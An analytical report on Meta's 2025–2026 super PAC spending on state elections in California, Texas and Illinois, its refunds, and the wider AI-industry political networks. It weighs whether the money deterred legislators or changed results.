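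Meta instead gave $950,000 in May to a committee supporting Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general. The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, noted that polls by then showed Becerra was most likely to become governor, and argued that Zuckerberg wanted Becerra to feel some obligation. Steyer for Governor, the campaign of Tom Steyer, a rival Democrat who proposed taxing AI, said in *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs* that Meta was trying to stop the one candidate who would hold it to account. Both explanations fit the timing, but both come from critics. After the primary, some of Mahan's backers also moved to Becerra, including Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to Pho (2026) in *After tough primary loss, some Silicon Valley donors regroup to back Becerra*.

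### Does a large fund deter legislators?

Critics say Meta's fund can influence legislators without being spent, because those who see its size worry about a future election. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that the spending has a "chilling effect" even on legislators whom nobody has attacked.

A $20 million fund could plausibly worry far more legislators than it could target, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill doesn't know whom Meta will target, and the company doesn't have to say. Outside spending on legislative races had reached $128 million by 29 October 2026, or about $1.3 million for each of the 100 seats up for election. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about 15 races.

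Meta told CalMatters the money was meant "to help elect state political candidates" of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". It also says it expects nothing in return for a campaign contribution. But openly funding its allies gives their opponents in the legislature something to fear, even if Meta doesn't intend to frighten anyone.

Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat, said that the new technology money, including that of California Leads, scared him, and warned of a "generational" shift in the state's politics, according to Awesome Capital (2026). He was speaking at an event promoting children's online safety, so he was still willing to speak publicly about a subject that matters a great deal to Meta.

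The votes of September 2025 count against a strong version of the argument. Less than three weeks after Meta announced META California, the Legislature had passed SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064. The governor, who vetoed AB 1064, could not seek re-election because of term limits. But the Legislature voted nine months before the primary, before any legislator had seen what the new committees could do to a candidate like Briceño. The votes also would not reflect bills that nobody introduced or clauses that sponsors dropped in advance.

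A better test would compare the AI bills and votes of legislators who face a difficult primary with those of legislators who are leaving office, before and after August 2025. If deterrence works, the first group should have become more cautious than the second. The 2028 elections may give legislators further reason to worry. Holtzclaw reports that Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, said after the November results that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas".

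## What did Meta's super PACs do in other states, and how much did they spend?

Outside California, Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, the super PAC it launched in September 2025. Its committees for Republicans and Democrats had spent only about $2 million by the end of March 2026, nearly all of it on primaries in Texas and Illinois. That summer, the super PAC returned almost half of the $45 million to Meta.

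### One fund and two party committees

Brian Baker runs the American Technology Excellence Project with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. At the launch, Baker called for state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it", Quartz reported. Meta expected the project to finance two smaller committees, the Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Candidates probably find it easier to accept help from separate committees, since few in a Democratic primary would want support from a group that also backs Republicans.

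ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, which draw on the committees' tax filings, list Khaki Brownlow as treasurer of the Republican committee and Nhi Pham as treasurer of the Democratic one. Both committees named Meta as a related organisation and gave the same purpose, to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates", without mentioning AI. Meta said it preferred incumbents and open seats, an approach that would seldom require it to campaign against a sitting legislator whose vote it might later want.

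The widely reported total of $65 million is this $45 million plus the $20 million Meta gave META California. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes the money as going to two super PACs. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, follows the New York Times in reporting that it went to four. The accounts differ only in whether they include the party committees.

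It is less clear whether the party committees' money came out of the $45 million. Each took in $2.75 million between January and March 2026. Waltens, an editor at the news site Texas Scorecard, attributes the Texas committee's February income to Meta and does not mention the American Technology Excellence Project. In June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker built on public filings, still listed that fund as dormant. If Meta paid the party committees directly, their $5.5 million was in addition to the $65 million.

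### Texas

The Forge the Future Project reported receiving $1.365 million in February and spending more than $1.2 million on candidates before the Republican primary on 3 March, according to Waltens. Nearly all the spending went through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone calls. This was a small sum for that election, which The Texas Tribune (2026) called the most expensive March primary in the state's history.

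About $495,000, or 40 per cent of the money, supported Kelly Hancock, the acting comptroller. Another $520,000 supported three candidates for the state Senate: Trent Ashby ($194,000), David Cook ($174,000) and Brett Ligon ($152,000). The remaining $215,000 or so supported eight members of the state House, ranging from nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris to just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez.

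Hancock is an odd choice for a campaign about state AI laws, because the comptroller doesn't vote on them. The office collects taxes, awards state contracts and manages a programme for expanding internet access. Meta has not said publicly what it wants from Texas. It owns AI data-centre campuses there, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the 2027 session, The Texas Tribune reported. With so much property in Texas, Meta has an interest in who runs the state's finances, which may explain the support for Hancock better than any AI bill does.

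Hancock lost to Don Huffines, a former state senator, by 57.4 per cent to 23.7 per cent, according to Branch Politics' *Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, Republican Primary*. Meta had spent about one dollar for each of Hancock's 489,747 votes. Governor Greg Abbott, who had appointed Hancock, was a more important outside supporter than Meta, spending millions on his behalf in the last days of the campaign, The Texas Tribune reported.

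Meta's reported advertisement for Hancock did not mention AI, and neither did most advertisements by AI-funded groups in the state's congressional races. One presented Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune. Polls showed that most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres near them, which gave the groups good reason to avoid the subject. Meta's committee was easier to identify than most because it reported its spending under the name "Forge the Future Project with Meta".

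About 60 per cent of the Texas money went to the 11 legislative candidates, and the House members among them had the usual advantages of incumbency, so Hancock's defeat is not a fair measure of the whole effort.

### Illinois

In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four Democratic primaries for the state House, and only one of its candidates won. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called this a "dismal showing". The committee's tax filing gives a slightly lower total, $694,332 through March.

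These were large sums for such races. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) reports that independent expenditures in all the state's legislative primaries two years earlier totaled a little over $500,000. Meta alone had spent more than that by 13 March, four days before the vote. But the sports-betting company DraftKings spent far more than Meta through a committee called American Future, often on the same candidates.

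| Candidate | Seat | Meta's spending by 13 March | American Future's spending by 13 March | Result on 17 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | 12th District, open | $230,000 | None reported | Won with 47.8% |
| Adam Braun | 13th District, open | $172,000 | $468,000, partly against a rival | Lost to Demi Palecek |
| Aja Kearney | 34th District, open | At most $159,000, shared with Andrade | $291,000 | Lost, 41% to 59% |
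| Jaime Andrade | 40th District, incumbent | At most $159,000, shared with Kearney | $364,000, partly against his opponent | Lost, 44.3% to 55.7% |

The vote shares come from Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026) and, for Kearney's race, also from The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*.

Kendrick, the only winner, was also endorsed by the legislator giving up the seat, and finished about 25 points ahead of his nearest rival. Andrade, who had held his seat since 2013, had backing from Meta and DraftKings. A committee led by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks had also spent $346,000 supporting him and attacking his opponent, the community organiser Miguel Alvelo-Rivera. In Braun's race, American Future spent some of its money attacking James O'Brien, but Palecek won and O'Brien came second.

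None of the four candidates Meta backed had led on AI policy, either for or against regulation. Advocates told Transformer, in *AI's next big blue battleground*, that Meta wanted the candidates' votes on broad measures backed by Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, including a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres and several social media policies. That is the advocates' interpretation, but it fits with Meta's support for a comptroller in Texas. In both states, Meta seems to have cared at least as much about data centres and its older business as about rules for AI models.

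The money may also have hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Transformer found that opponents drew attention to the technology industry's spending and that some candidates publicly tried to distance themselves from it. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project thought candidates would now "think twice about accepting this support". But candidates can only denounce an independent expenditure, because they have no way to refuse it.

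Meta had promised to run only positive messages. Miller warned that the promise could change, and thought the primaries might be a test after which companies such as Meta and DraftKings could start attacking incumbents.

### Other states and the refunds

By 22 June Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million on candidates, all of it in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The tracker's state filings came only from those two states, so it could have missed spending elsewhere. In their tax filings, the Republican and Democratic committees together reported spending $2.05 million from January to March. The Texas and Illinois primaries account for almost all of that, so the committees spent very little on races in other states before April. They ended March with about $3.4 million unspent.

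The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August 2026, and META California refunded $3 million in August, according to Anastasakos, citing the New York Times. That left $40 million of the original $65 million, with $23 million in the national fund and $17 million in the California fund. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them further.

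Meta may have taken the money back simply because it was not being used. The national fund had so much more than its party committees were using that it could return half without cancelling anything, and by August many of the primaries where a state-level donor can have the most effect were over. But Meta could have left the money in the fund for later elections, and instead took it back three months before the midterms.

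Meta may also have decided that its money was doing harm. The Illinois results were poor, and other donors were becoming cautious too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PAC networks. A third explanation, that Meta was winning in Washington and no longer needed the states, seems unlikely because Congress had not passed preemption and the proposal to trade it for child-safety legislation had failed. No evidence connects the refunds to Kaplan, whose departure became public two months later.

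In the autumn of 2025, Meta was prepared to spend $65 million, but that figure is a poor measure of what it did in these elections. Its committees spent about 3 per cent of that sum in Texas and Illinois, the two states outside California where filings show they were active.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future worked mainly on Congress, where it wanted members who would support federal preemption. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with Brockman and his wife, Anna. Like Meta, it has one arm for each party. American Mission supports Republicans, and Think Big works in Democratic races.

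Meta was not the only AI company or donor group active in state politics. In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. A nonprofit in its network supported them through "awareness campaigns". The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose what these cost, so Meta's share of the total spending is impossible to calculate.

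Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards and wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than $21 million of this went to the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent did not elect an ally of the industry.

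After that, both networks became much more careful. Sledge found at the end of October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had a large reserve in July. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

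Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but many of the Republicans it had supported also lost, and the national Democratic wave would have defeated some of them anyway.

Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. That figure doesn't measure Meta's record because it covers federal races, in which Leading the Future and Public First did the spending. Meta's committees supported candidates for state office, so a Senate candidate's defeat in South Carolina doesn't show how well Meta chose its candidates for the Texas House.

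### Did the money change any results?

Groups choose whom to support partly by who is likely to win, so a high success rate can reflect good forecasting. On 19 May all five congressional candidates supported by AI super PACs won their primaries. One of them, Val Hoyle of Oregon, was a sitting member of Congress who took 78 per cent of the vote, and she would surely have won without the $292,000 that Think Big spent on her. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the industry's strategy was to "elect kindred spirits", meaning candidates who already agree with it. Such candidates can win without anyone changing their mind about AI.

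Losses can mislead in the opposite direction. A group that wants to protect an ally spends most when the ally is in trouble, so its money looks useless even if it helps. Andrade lost by 11 points despite help from three wealthy committees. Without them he might have lost by 20, but their support might also have lost him votes by making his opponent look like the independent candidate, and the result is compatible with either explanation.

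Separating these effects would require estimating how each candidate would have done without Meta's spending. Sixteen candidates in two states are too few for that, especially when DraftKings, Abbott and others were spending larger sums on some of the same candidates. Olander and Sheridan report in *More than $30M in outside spending shaped Illinois primaries* that one campaign-finance reformer doubted, given the low turnout, that outside spending had made Illinois voters enthusiastic about anyone. But low turnout can also make advertising more valuable, because it takes fewer extra votes to win.

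Kendrick led by about 25 points, so Meta's $230,000 probably did not decide his race. Hancock's defeat is also weak evidence that Meta's methods are ineffective. Public polls had shown Huffines ahead for weeks, and half a million dollars of advertising was unlikely to close a gap that ended at 34 points.
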